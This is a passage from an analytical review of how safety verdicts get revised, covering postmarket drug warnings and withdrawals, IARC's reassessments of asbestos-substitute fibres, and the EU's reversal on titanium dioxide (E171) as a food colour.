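Newer studies also count less serious label changes, which are far more common. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016) followed 278 drugs that the FDA approved between late 2002 and 2014. One left the market, 35 had a serious outcome, and 202 had some safety-related change. The published version, *Postmarket Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entity (NME) Drugs* (Pinnow, Amr and colleagues, 2018), reports a slightly lower figure, 195 drugs with at least one safety update. Updates were most frequent between the second and eighth years after approval.

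*Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs* (Zhu and Liu, 2022) counted changes in seven sections of a drug's label as well as more serious actions. By this measure, 315 of the 338 drugs approved from 2007 to 2017 had at least one safety event. Eighty-two had a serious one, meaning a withdrawal, boxed warning, safety communication or new risk-management programme.

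| Study and approval years | Drugs | Follow-up | Withdrawn for safety | Serious action | Any safety action or label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues, US, 1975–1999 | 548 | up to 25 years | 2.9% | 10.2% | not counted |
| Lexchin, Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 3 to 23 years | 4.2% | not counted | not counted |
| Downing and colleagues, US, 2001–2010 | 222 | median 11.7 years | at most 1.4% | 32.0% | not counted |
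| Pinnow, US, 2002–2014 | 278 | 1 to 13 years | 0.4% | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Zhu and Liu, US, 2007–2017 | 338 | median 7.7 years | 0.9% | 24.3% | 93.2% |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, US, 1999–2018 | 214 | median 6.7 years | 0% | 14.5% | 69.2% |
| *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs*, US accelerated approvals, 2011–2020 | 52 | at least 4 years | 3.8% | not combined | 69.2% |

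The share of drug approvals counted as revised depends more on the definition of a revision than on which drugs are studied. Within Pinnow's single group of drugs, it rises from 0.4% to 72.7% as the definition widens. Studies also define "serious action" differently. Downing and colleagues included safety communications, which partly explains why their figure is higher than Lasser's despite a shorter follow-up. For 23 of the 31 orphan drugs with a severe event, the event was only a stronger version of a boxed warning the drug already carried.

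Withdrawal comes closest to contradicting an approval, because it usually means that a drug's benefits no longer seem to outweigh its harms. But it is a crude measure of safety. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that withdrawals are too rare to compare over time and that factors other than safety can influence them. The broadest definition is too inclusive, because it counts a minor addition to the list of side effects the same as a new risk of death.

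The combined rate of boxed warnings and withdrawals is probably the most useful measure for deciding how far to trust a new approval. In Lasser's study, roughly one drug in ten was later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, and the estimate rises to about one in five after adjusting for incomplete follow-up.

Less serious revisions can continue for many years. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues (2025) examined 37 drugs that the FDA had approved at least ten years earlier. All but two had gained a new entry in the label's "warnings and precautions" section, and 81% had gained one five or more years after approval. The average number of these warnings per drug rose from 5.1 at approval to 8.5 after ten years, though new ones appeared more slowly as the drugs aged.

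### The evidence behind withdrawals

Onakpoya and colleagues also recorded the best evidence available before each of the 462 withdrawals they studied. For 330 products, or 71%, it was case reports or similarly weak evidence, a category that includes case-control studies, which compare people who have an illness with people who do not. Individual randomised trials were the best evidence for 27 products, or 6%, and systematic reviews for another six. For 56 products, the best evidence was reasoning about how the drug works.

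Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, at 18%, while heart damage accounted for 14%. This ranking includes only detected harms, so it may understate heart attacks and other common illnesses that doctors seldom blame on a drug.

The share of withdrawals based on case reports has fallen among newer drugs:

| Decade of launch | Products later withdrawn | Case reports as best evidence |
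|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 68 | 58 (85%) |
| 1960s | 88 | 65 (74%) |
| 1970s | 77 | 54 (70%) |
| 1980s | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| 1990s | 45 | 27 (60%) |
| 2000–2008 | 26 | 9 (35%) |

(The percentages follow from the counts. The published text gives 64% for the 1990s.)

The last row contains few products, and more drugs from that period may have been withdrawn since the search ended in 2014. But incomplete follow-up probably does not explain the decline. Case reports usually arrive sooner than the results of long trials, so a short follow-up should favour them. Regulators and companies seem to have had better evidence for the more recent withdrawals.

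### Whether withdrawals have become faster

Onakpoya and colleagues found that newer drugs left the market sooner after launch, which they attribute mainly to earlier reports of harm. Among all 462 products, the median time from launch to the first report of harm was eight years, and the median from that report to the first withdrawal was six. For products launched after 1960, the medians were four and three years. Among these later products, however, the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently.

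As with the invented products, incomplete follow-up alone could produce this trend. If every drug had the same small yearly chance of withdrawal, the median time to withdrawal among drugs withdrawn by 2014 would be about 22 years for those launched in 1970 and seven years for those launched in 2000.

Lasser and colleagues list 16 American withdrawals by date, which allows a rough check on whether withdrawals became faster. Eight of these drugs were approved between 1975 and 1987, and their median time to withdrawal was 1.9 years. The median for the eight approved from 1988 onwards was 1.5 years, but slow withdrawals in that group had at most 12 years to appear. All six withdrawn drugs approved before 1985 left the market within two and a half years. This is a small sample from one country, but it shows little sign that withdrawals became faster after 1975.

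Some improvement over a longer period is still likely. Many of the older products in the worldwide review went on sale before regulators had organised systems for collecting reports of side effects. Onakpoya and colleagues report that from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half overall. This is fairly good evidence of faster action if they grouped these products by year of withdrawal, but it has the same problem as the trend if they grouped them by year of launch.

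### Faster approval and later revision

In 1992 the US Congress passed a law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to speed up its reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compares drugs approved before and after the law at up to sixteen years of follow-up. It found that 21.2% of drugs approved before the law acquired a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 26.7% of those approved afterwards. The comparison accounts for newer drugs' shorter time on the market. But the researchers could not establish that the law caused the difference, and the kinds of drugs and the search for side effects may also have changed.

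Results are more mixed in studies of individual approval routes. *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes an analysis in which drugs on faster routes had a 38% higher rate of safety-related label changes. Zhu and Liu found no simple increase in risk with each extra faster programme a drug used. Drugs that used one had a lower risk of any first safety event than drugs that used none (hazard ratio 0.63), but drugs that used three or more had about four times the risk of a serious event, though with a wide margin of error (1.7 to 10.2 times).

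The pattern is clearest for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on an indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, while further trials continue. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events for these drugs as for others, after adjusting for other characteristics. Pinnow also found a higher risk. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports a study that linked accelerated approval, but not the other fast routes, with more safety changes. Among the 52 accelerated cancer approvals in the table, the median time to the first safety action was 2.2 years.

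Thin evidence is a plausible explanation. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that new uses of cancer drugs approved without these trials were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. But the number of patients alone has been a poor predictor. The study reported in Pink Sheet generally found no link between smaller pre-approval safety databases and later safety events. In Bouwman's European data, medicines that later lost their authorisation for any reason had been studied in more people than those still on the market (a median of 1,710 against 947), though the difference could be due to chance.

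Review length is not a simple predictor of revisions either. In the study by Downing and colleagues, drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as other drugs, which may reflect pressure to decide on time. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, perhaps because their applications had unusually clear evidence.

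Safety events are also more common for some types of drugs than others. Fricker, reporting on the same study for the cancer news service ecancer, writes that 60% of psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Orphan drugs intended for long-term use had 2.8 times as many safety events in their first five years as other orphan drugs. Results are less consistent for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. Downing and colleagues found nearly twice as many events for biologics as for conventional drugs, while Zhu and Liu found no significant difference.

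### What a new warning can mean

A drug's label gets a new warning only when someone finds a problem that the original label missed. A drug may go without new warnings because it is safe, because few people take it, or because nobody has looked closely. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of side effects reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system.

The record of cancer drugs given accelerated approval suggests that closer study leads to more warnings. Of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required trials after approval included a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem, so the extra study may not explain the whole difference. But new warnings were also more common among drugs that the FDA later moved from accelerated to traditional approval (26 of 33) than among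 those whose original use lost its approval (3 of 11). The drugs moved to traditional approval had probably been studied and used more, so their higher rate of warnings doesn't show that they were more dangerous.

In Canada, reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%, but the share of drugs withdrawn barely changed. Lexchin therefore suggests that the system may have changed, with better monitoring making up for weaker reviews. The withdrawal figures alone cannot show whether this happened or the system stayed the same.

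Regulators can also avoid a later revision by requiring a warning when they approve a drug. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* covers 174 drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. FDA reviewers had disagreed about 42 of them, for example over safety or which patients should take the drug. Later safety actions affected 38.1% of these, compared with 62.1% of the drugs without a recorded disagreement. The disputed drugs were more likely to have carried a boxed warning from the start. Open disagreement may have led to more cautious labels, though the study cannot show that it did.

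Most revisions add risks. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* tracks Japanese risk-management plans, which list a drug's known risks, its suspected risks and the gaps in the evidence. Over eight years, each plan gained an average of 1.37 concerns and lost 0.18. All the deleted concerns were gaps in the evidence. Fourteen of the 119 suspected risks became known risks, and none was removed as unfounded. Some revisions do move towards "safe". Of the 37 cancer drugs that Stefanovski and colleagues studied, four ended up with fewer boxed warnings than they had at approval, and ten ended up with more.

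## Asbestos substitutes, from the first clearances to the re-evaluations

Most later changes to drug labels add risks, but the record for the fibres that replaced asbestos is more mixed. In 1988 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) listed glass, rock and slag wool as possible causes of cancer. IARC relaxed that judgment in 2001 because of better evidence, but similar tests gave it more reason to worry about ceramic fibres.

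Asbestos itself stayed in use for about a century after the first warnings. British factory inspectors reported harm from its dust in 1898, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked it to lung cancer in textile workers. In 1976, IARC concluded that all the commercial forms tested caused cancer in animals and that many exposed workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen (Lemen, 2004). Asbestos cancers typically appear several decades after first exposure, so people continue to fall ill long after a ban. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, makes up more than 90% of the asbestos ever used. Australia banned it only in 1989, the Netherlands in 1993 and the United Kingdom in 1999, according to IARC's *About Asbestos*. WHO's *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2014) estimates that all forms of asbestos together kill at least 107,000 people a year. At nine meetings between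 2006 and 2023, governments discussed adding chrysotile to a treaty list of hazardous chemicals in international trade but never agreed to do so, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*.

### The replacements and the first assurances

Different fibres replaced asbestos in different products. Builders insulate with glass wool, rock wool and slag wool, spun from molten glass, rock or smelting waste. Refractory ceramic fibres, which withstand higher temperatures, line furnaces. The Government of Canada's *Consultation on regulatory approach to prohibit asbestos* lists several alternatives for brake pads and clutches, including para-aramid, a very strong synthetic fibre sold as Kevlar and Twaron.

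Manufacturers began producing the glassy fibres commercially in the early twentieth century, long before regulators required safety tests for building materials, so the first assurances about glass wool came from studies of people already making it. Hartwig (2025), in *Glaswolle, Halbwertszeit < 40 Tage*, a German assessment of glass wool, describes a study of 52 to 70 factory workers who had spent 12 to 24 years in their jobs. Their lung function, chest X-rays and reported symptoms did not differ from those of unexposed people. In another study, of 1,028 workers in seven factories, non-smokers had normal lung function, but among smokers, shadows on the X-rays became more common with higher fibre exposure. Hartwig relies on neither study, because neither could detect early inflammation.

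Early animal tests were also reassuring, but many could not have found a hazard. In one experiment, rats inhaled either glass fibre or amosite, a form of asbestos known to cause cancer. Two of 11 rats in the glass group developed tumours, compared with three of 11 in the amosite group and none of 13 controls. IARC later judged the test inconclusive because exposure was short, the groups were small and none of the fibres was longer than 10 micrometres (0.01 mm).

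Even less was known about ceramic fibres. Manufacturers had been selling them since the 1950s, but when IARC (1988) first assessed them, it had no data on cancer in exposed people.

### What makes a fibre dangerous

Only thin fibres can reach the deepest parts of the lung. Regulators usually count fibres less than 3 µm thick, more than 5 µm long and at least three times as long as they are thick. Coarser fibres can irritate the skin, eyes and throat but do not reach the deep lung.

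Length matters because it affects whether the lung can clear a fibre. Cells called macrophages engulf particles and carry them away, but they cannot fully engulf a fibre of about 20 µm or longer. Macrophages that fail to engulf a fibre keep releasing inflammatory substances, including reactive forms of oxygen that can damage DNA. In animal studies, lasting inflammation is associated with scarring and tumours.

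A long, thin fibre may still do little harm if it soon dissolves or breaks. According to *Nanoparticles*, a review of particle hazards, glassy fibres tend to snap crosswise into pieces short enough for macrophages to remove, whereas the more durable kinds of asbestos split lengthwise. This produces more fibres, which are thinner but just as long.

Mearl Stanton of the US National Cancer Institute did much to establish that a fibre's size affects whether it causes cancer. His team placed durable minerals directly on the lung lining of female rats and waited for more than a year. *Relation of Particle Dimension to Carcinogenicity in Amphibole Asbestoses* (Stanton, Layard and colleagues, 1981) reported 72 such experiments. Fibres no more than 0.25 µm thick and more than 8 µm long caused the most cancers, according to *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, which applies the same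 reasoning to nanotubes. Macrophages had engulfed the short and thick fibres but hardly any of the long, thin ones. Because so many different minerals had similar effects, Stanton and colleagues concluded that size and durability mattered more than chemistry.

If asbestos caused cancer because of the shape of its fibres, substitutes such as glass fibre might cause it too, provided their fibres had the same shape and lasted long enough in the body.

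Laboratories can measure durability by passing a fluid like that in the lung over the fibres. If a fibre loses k nanograms of material per square centimetre of surface each hour, and has density ρ and diameter D, its radius shrinks by k/ρ an hour, and it disappears after

t = ρD / 2k

Hartwig gives a dissolution rate of 100 ng/cm² per hour for one insulation wool, MMVF11, and 300 for another, MMVF10. At glass wool's density of about 2.5 g/cm³, a fibre 1 µm thick would dissolve in about 52 days if it were MMVF11 and about 17 days if it were MMVF10. The rate for amosite is below 1, so an amosite fibre of the same thickness would last more than 14 years.

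Fibres in real lungs do not always follow this formula. After rats had inhaled the two wools for five days, half of the MMVF11 fibres longer than 20 µm disappeared within 6 days, while the same loss took 44 days for MMVF10. The laboratory rates had predicted the opposite order. Breakage may explain part of the difference. The method of exposure also matters a great deal. When researchers instead put MMVF11 into rats' windpipes in salt water (instillation), half of the long fibres remained after 107 days.

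### IARC's evaluations of 1988 and 2001

IARC grades evidence from humans and from animals separately, then assigns an overall group. Group 2B means "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and Group 3 means the agent is not classifiable. Evidence graded "inadequate" cannot show whether an effect exists, so it is not evidence of safety.

| Fibre | 1988: animals | 1988: humans | 1988: group | 2001: animals | 2001: humans | 2001: group |
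|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass wool for insulation | sufficient | inadequate | 2B | limited | inadequate | 3 |
| Special-purpose glass fibres | no separate evaluation | no separate evaluation | – | sufficient | no separate evaluation | 2B |
| Continuous glass filament | inadequate | inadequate | 3 | inadequate | inadequate | 3 |
| Rock wool | limited | limited | 2B | limited | inadequate | 3 |
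| Slag wool | inadequate | limited | 2B | limited | inadequate | 3 |
| Refractory ceramic fibres | sufficient | no data | 2B | sufficient | inadequate | 2B |

Continuous filament, used in textiles and to reinforce plastics, stayed in Group 3. The fibres tested were more than 3 µm thick, and neither animals nor workers showed a convincing excess of cancer.

In 1988 the case against glass wool rested on experiments that bypassed normal breathing. Implanting or injecting it next to the lungs caused tumours in four of five rat studies, and injecting it into the abdomen did so in all eight. Inhaled glass wool caused no significant increase in tumours, but this was weak evidence of safety because inhaled crocidolite (blue asbestos), which was used to check that the tests worked, had caused no significant increase either.

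Researchers then ran longer inhalation tests with better-prepared fibres. In the main rat study of MMVF10 and MMVF11, the animals breathed one of three concentrations for six hours a day, five days a week, for up to two years. The highest concentrations were 232 and 246 fibres per millilitre, whereas workers' average exposure is generally below 0.5. IARC's *Summary of Data Reported and Evaluation* (2002), from its October 2001 meeting, reports no significant increase in lung tumours and no mesotheliomas in rats that inhaled insulation glass wool. Asbestos caused both in these tests, unlike in the earlier ones.

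IARC also separated insulation wool from special-purpose glass fibres, which are thin and used in filters and batteries. Some of these thin fibres caused lung tumours and mesotheliomas in rats that inhaled them. The 1988 category of "glass wool" had been too broad, and dividing it allowed IARC to relax its judgment for most of the market while keeping its warning for the special-purpose fibres.

The verdict on rock and slag wool changed because of the human evidence, even though IARC had raised its grade for the animal evidence on slag wool from inadequate to limited. In 1988 IARC saw a significant excess of lung cancer in the American and European studies combined, and thought smoking was an unlikely explanation, although the studies had not measured it directly. By 2001 researchers had information on smoking, and the American excess disappeared once they allowed for it. In Europe the risk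 still rose with time since first exposure, but a more detailed comparison of workers with and without lung cancer found no increase in risk with greater fibre exposure.

Ceramic fibres stayed in Group 2B because they caused tumours in the kind of inhalation tests that the wools had passed. Rats developed significantly more lung tumours and a few mesotheliomas, and hamsters developed significantly more mesotheliomas. In Hartwig's comparison, a ceramic fibre scarred rats' lungs after six months at about 30 milligrams per cubic metre, while the two insulation wools caused no scarring in two years at similar concentrations. Studies of production workers in the United States and Europe had also found pleural plaques, thickened patches on the lining of the lungs that are common after exposure to asbestos. The plaques suggest that the fibres affect the tissue where mesothelioma begins, though they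 are probably not a step towards cancer.

The wools were under suspicion for 13 years, from 1988 to 2001. Their move to Group 3 was a reversal towards "safe", but it would not pass Hansen and Tickner's test for a false alarm, because the test requires high confidence that the risk is absent and Group 3 means only that convincing evidence is lacking.

Other assessors moved more slowly. *Glasswool (Respirable Size)*, in the tenth edition of the US Report on Carcinogens, still listed glass wool fine enough to inhale as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. In 2011 the US government narrowed that listing to certain inhalable fibres. The Insulation Institute, an industry body, describes in *Epidemiology Update Affirms IARC 2002 Conclusion* a later review in which independent scientists found that IARC's decision remained valid.

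### Whether the tests were good enough

Scientists disagree mainly about whether to trust inhalation or injection studies. Two insulation glass wools caused no increase in tumours when rats inhaled them, but they did cause mesotheliomas when researchers injected about a billion fibres into the abdomen.

Supporters of injection argue that rats are poor substitutes for people in inhalation tests. The experts at a 2005 WHO workshop noted that inhaled asbestos causes lung tumours less readily in rats than in humans, at comparable exposures and comparable amounts in the lung. A smaller share of inhaled long fibres reaches the deep lung in rats than in humans. Rats also clear half of the particles from their lungs in about 70 days, while humans take several hundred. The experts called abdominal injection a useful and sensitive test. It is also fairly specific, because rats injected with salt water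 alone developed no mesotheliomas in several studies.

Injection tests can also distinguish between fibres. In an experiment that Hartwig describes, MMVF11 caused mesotheliomas in 12 of 40 rats at 0.4 billion fibres and in 16 of 24 at 1 billion. A faster-dissolving glass wool caused them in only 3 of 40 rats at 2.7 billion fibres and 4 of 40 at 5 billion. Another injection study, *Influence of fibre length, dissolution and biopersistance on the production of mesothelioma*, linked tumours to the number of fibres longer than 20 µm and to how long fibres lasted in the lung.

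The opposing argument is that injection bypasses most of the body's defences. A billion fibres is nearly 30 times the number found in rats' lungs after 13 weeks of exposure to the highest concentration of MMVF10 in one study, and very few inhaled fibres reach the abdomen. Tests on rats may also overstate the danger of a slowly dissolving fibre. Britain's Institute of Occupational Medicine (IOM) notes that a fibre lasting one or two years can cause a tumour in a rat but may not last long enough to cause one in a human. IARC adds that dissolving shortens a fibre's stay more in people than in rats, because human lungs clear particles more slowly.

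The inhalation tests are probably the better guide to the risk for workers, now that asbestos has caused tumours in these tests, as expected. But this shows only that the tests can detect something about as dangerous as asbestos. By the arithmetic used earlier for drug trials, if a tumour almost never occurs naturally, a group of 100 rats would reliably show it only if the fibre caused it in at least 3% of them. The very high exposures partly offset this weakness. Hartwig also reports more adenomas, which are benign tumours, at the higher concentrations of both insulation wools, although IARC found no significant increase in lung tumours.

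Inhalation and injection studies agree more than the dispute suggests. *Influence of characteristics of inhaled fibres on development of tumours* pooled rat inhalation studies and found that tumours depended mainly on how many fibres were thinner than 1 µm and longer than 20 µm, and on how quickly the fibres dissolved. The analysis had data on only a few types of fibre, but the injection studies point to much the same properties.

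Manufacturers could therefore design safer fibres. The experimental fibre X607 is made in much the same way as ceramic fibre, but contains about 0.2% aluminium oxide instead of 48%. It dissolves more than three times as fast as MMVF10 in the laboratory and caused no significant increase in tumours in a two-year inhalation test. IARC declined to give these newer fibres an overall classification, partly because it had no human data.

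### Para-aramid and the 2005 workshop

Organic fibres were formally reviewed while the European Union was considering a ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile, since a ban made sense only if the substitutes were safer. Wilbourn (1997) reports that 19 experts met at IARC in October 1996 to evaluate several materials, including para-aramid fibrils, the fine strands that peel off the main fibre. IARC placed the fibrils in Group 3.

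*Comparative hazards of chrysotile asbestos and its substitutes* (1999) compared chrysotile with para-aramid, polyvinyl alcohol (PVA) and cellulose, and judged chrysotile intrinsically more hazardous than all three. Much of the argument was based on fibre diameter, because fibres too thick to inhale can do little harm to the lungs. Leprince notes that the EU adopted its ban on chrysotile in July 1999, with a deadline of January 2005.

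This was a comparative verdict. A substitute can be much safer than asbestos and still harm people, just as HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In November 2005 the WHO workshop in Lyon considered 15 substitutes, including synthetic wools, and roughly grouped most of them by hazard.

| Hazard group | Substitutes |
|---|---|
| High | Potassium octatitanate; long attapulgite fibres; durable synthetic wools |
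| Medium | Para-aramid |
| Low | Carbon fibres; cellulose too thick to inhale; wollastonite; xonotlite; short attapulgite fibres; synthetic wools that dissolve quickly |
| Too little evidence | PVA, polyethylene, polyvinyl chloride and polypropylene fibres; graphite whiskers; cellulose fine enough to inhale |

The experts could not agree on magnesium sulphate whiskers. They rated para-aramid a medium hazard because it releases fibres that are similar in size to known carcinogens, last in the body and had affected animals' lungs. They assessed hazard, meaning the capacity to cause harm, and did not estimate how much of each fibre people would breathe in.

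Potassium octatitanate, a heat-resistant asbestos substitute with long, thin, durable fibres, shows why the workshop's distinctions were useful. In an early inhalation test, one hamster in each of three exposed groups developed mesothelioma, but no rats or guinea pigs developed tumours of the lung lining. Injection into the abdomen had caused many mesotheliomas in two species. In 2019, *Carcinogenic effect of potassium octatitanate (POT) fibers in the lung and pleura* reported that the fibres were also carcinogenic in rats when placed directly in the lungs.

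Official summaries can easily omit these distinctions. The Australian government's *Chrysotile Asbestos factsheet* (republished November 2025) states that "safe and effective substitutes" are now possible for every product that once contained asbestos. That may well be true, but it depends on choosing the right substitute for each product.

### European classification and workplace limits

The EU has classified glassy fibres since 1997 mainly by composition. Its directive 97/69/EC treated fibres with more than 18% of certain metal oxides as suspected carcinogens. It put those with 18% or less, which include refractory ceramic fibres, in a stricter category. In 2017 the EU set a workplace limit of 0.3 ceramic fibres per millilitre of air.

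A wool can avoid the European cancer label by passing any one of several tests. One test requires fibres longer than 20 µm to have a half-life below 10 days after inhalation, and another requires a half-life below 40 days after instillation. On the figures Hartwig gives, MMVF11 would pass the first with 6 days and fail the second with 107. Germany's workplace rules can classify a fibre as a carcinogen if its half-life after instillation exceeds 40 days, so MMVF11 could count as a carcinogen there even though it would avoid the European label.

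Germany's workplace rules treat wools that pass its 40-day test as non-carcinogenic. Hartwig's assessment, published in December 2025 for the country's standing commission on workplace hazards, instead puts them in Carcinogen Category 4. The commission expects no cancer from these wools as long as exposure stays below a limit of 0.1 milligrams of respirable dust per cubic metre.

The commission had no adequate inhalation studies of these wools, so it used studies of the more durable MMVF10 and MMVF11. Both had caused slight irritation in rats' lungs at the lowest concentrations tested, 3.1 and 4.8 milligrams per cubic metre. The commission then allowed for differences between rats and people, including working life, breathing and lung clearance. If workplace dust resembled the dust in the MMVF10 test, the limit would correspond to roughly 0.9 fibres per millilitre. That is above the average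 exposure IARC reported in 2001, though some jobs, such as blowing loose insulation into buildings, produce higher levels.

### How much human evidence there is

The best human evidence comes from workers who made the older wools. The main American study followed workers at 16 plants until 1992, and the main European study followed workers at 13 plants until 1990. American workers exposed to glass fibre died of respiratory cancer 6% more often than the local population. The excess did not grow with exposure, and smoking may explain it. Neither study found a convincing excess of mesothelioma, although one European glass wool worker died of it.

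These results make a danger on the scale of asbestos unlikely for the production workers, but they do not rule out a small one. Many workers had low exposure, and IARC noted that standard chest X-rays would not have revealed lung scarring from similarly low exposure to asbestos. The researchers also relied mainly on death certificates, which can miss mesothelioma. The 2005 workshop was more sceptical than IARC and called the human studies of the wools uninformative because of mixed exposures and other weaknesses.

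Enough time had passed for many cancers to appear in the earliest workers, but not in those hired later. A European worker hired in 1970 had only 20 years of follow-up, and asbestos cancers often take longer than that to appear. Evidence on builders who install or remove insulation was very limited, although their exposure may be higher and more irregular than that of factory workers.

Ceramic fibres have been on sale since the 1950s, long enough for the first workers exposed to them to develop latent cancers. But in 2001 IARC had only preliminary results on deaths among these workers, too few to judge the risk. The faster-dissolving wools have done better in animal tests, but they were only beginning to replace older products around 2001. Most people exposed to them have therefore had about 25 years or less to develop cancer, and Hartwig found the human studies insufficient to assess whether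 the wools cause it.

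## Nanomaterials and the dispute over titanium dioxide in food

Just as IARC had to judge thin special-purpose glass fibres separately from insulation wool, regulators may have to judge a powder's finest particles separately, because they may behave differently from the rest. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment that European food labels list as E171. Regulators cleared it in the 1960s, but in 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, concluded that it could no longer consider the colour safe. The EU then banned it in food. Expert committees for the UN, Britain, Canada and Australia considered much the same evidence and judged the colour acceptable.

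### Why very small particles can behave differently

The International Organization for Standardization defines the nanoscale as roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (nm). The upper limit is about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. A nanomaterial has at least one external dimension, or an internal or surface structure, in that range.

Grinding a material more finely leaves its chemical formula unchanged but alters other properties. Breaking a cube 250 nm wide into cubes 25 nm wide produces 1,000 pieces with ten times the total surface area. A solid reacts with living tissue at its surface, so the same weight of a finer material may have a larger effect. Very small particles can also cross barriers that stop larger ones. In the gut, specialised cells let a few particles through into patches of immune tissue, and some of those particles travel on to the liver and spleen.

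Titanium dioxide pigment looks white because particles of 200 to 300 nm scatter visible light well. Particles under 100 nm are transparent, so food makers have no use for them, but the manufacturing process produces a range of sizes. The nano-sized share differs depending on whether it is measured by mass or by number of particles. EFSA estimated in 2016 that it was less than 3.2% of E171 by mass. WHO's *Evaluation of certain food additives* describes samples in which it was between 11 and 45% by number. The two findings are compatible because small particles have so little mass. If 40 of every 100 particles were 60 nm across and the other 60 were 200 nm across, the small ones would make up less than 2% of the mass.

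### The early clearances and the 2016 opinion

The FDA first approved titanium dioxide for food in 1966, at up to 1% of the food's weight, according to *Use of Food Additive Titanium Dioxide (E171)*. In 1969 a joint expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization decided that the additive needed no numerical limit on daily intake, having found no significant absorption and no toxic effects in the studies then available. *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)*, a short explainer by the food scientists' institute IFST, notes that food additive approvals did not specify particle size.

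In 1979 the US National Cancer Institute reported the main cancer test, in which rats and mice ate the pigment for 103 weeks, in groups of 50 of each sex. The highest daily doses were 2,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for rats and 7,500 for mice, compared with the UN committee's high estimate of 10 for people. The investigators attributed no tumours to the pigment.

EFSA reassessed E171 in 2016 as part of a review of all the older additives. It had no concerns about DNA damage or the amounts people consumed, and found no sign that the colour caused cancer when eaten. But it declined to set an acceptable daily intake (the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk) because it lacked an extended 90-day toxicity study and a study of reproduction over more than one generation. It also noted that EU rules set no limits on the particle size of E171. In January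 2017 the European Commission asked companies for the missing data, and they promised a reproduction study by June 2020.

### The French ban

A rat study funded by the French food safety agency, ANSES, appeared shortly after the 2016 opinion. Bettini and colleagues gave rats 10 milligrams of E171 per kilogram a day in water for 100 days, after using ultrasound to break up clumps of particles. Four of the 11 treated rats, and none of the untreated rats, developed one to three aberrant crypt foci, which are clusters of abnormal glands in the colon that can precede cancer.

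ANSES wrote in April 2017 that the data did not call EFSA's assessment into question, and EFSA declined to reopen its opinion in 2018. ANSES reviewed the subject again in April 2019 and stressed the remaining uncertainties. The French government then suspended sales of food containing E171 for one year from 1 January 2020, and renewed the suspension annually.

EFSA responded to the second French review in May 2019 with the *EFSA statement on the review of the risks*. EFSA concluded that ANSES had identified no major new finding and had pointed again to data gaps that EFSA already knew about. France had therefore banned the colour on roughly the same evidence that EFSA considered compatible with continued use.

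### What changed in 2021

EFSA published its new opinion, *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021), on 6 May 2021. By then the agency had the promised reproduction study, which was largely reassuring. Rats that ate up to 1,000 milligrams of E171 per kilogram of body weight a day showed no effects on fertility or development and no aberrant crypt foci. A flaw in one part of the study prevented any conclusion about effects on the immune system.

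EFSA also had many newer publications, and for the first time it applied its 2018 guidance on nanotechnology to a food additive. That guidance covers materials that contain some nano-sized particles, even if they were not designed as nanomaterials. The panel therefore considered experiments on pure titanium dioxide nanoparticles. It gave little weight to experiments on particles under 30 nm, because such particles make up about 1% or less of E171 by number.

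The panel concluded from these experiments that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, although they do not seem to cause gene mutations. It found no clear relation between the results and the size or shape of the particles, so it could not identify a harmless size. Because it also could not tell whether there is a dose below which no damage occurs, it could not set a safe daily intake, and so it no longer considered E171 safe.

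The 2021 opinion was based on harm that the evidence could not rule out. EFSA's public summary, *Titanium dioxide*, describes the evidence for general toxic effects as "not conclusive", and nobody had shown that E171 had made anyone ill. Like the American decision of the 1970s on leaded petrol, the opinion reflected both new evidence and a more demanding standard, though for E171 the standard probably mattered more. As late as July 2019, EFSA had said that the new data on particle size gave it no reason to revise its view on DNA damage, but it recommended reassessing the toxicity studies under the new guidance.

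The EU's ban took full effect on 7 August 2022, though WHO gives the date of the regulation, 14 January 2022. The European Parliament had already argued for a ban because the colour is only cosmetic, which makes even a small doubt about its safety harder to accept.

The time from the UN committee's 1969 verdict to reversal was about 50 years if the French suspension counts, or about 53 if only the EU ban does. After EFSA's 2016 verdict, the first contrary evidence appeared within months, France acted after a little over three years, and EFSA changed its own conclusion after less than five.

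### Why other committees disagreed

The UN committee reaffirmed its 1969 verdict at a meeting in late 2023. Two scientists, Diane Benford and Maria José Frutos Fernández, are listed as participants in both this assessment and EFSA's.

| Question | EFSA, 2021 | UN committee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests are relevant? | Those on E171 and on nanoparticles over 30 nm | Those on E171 and very similar pigments |
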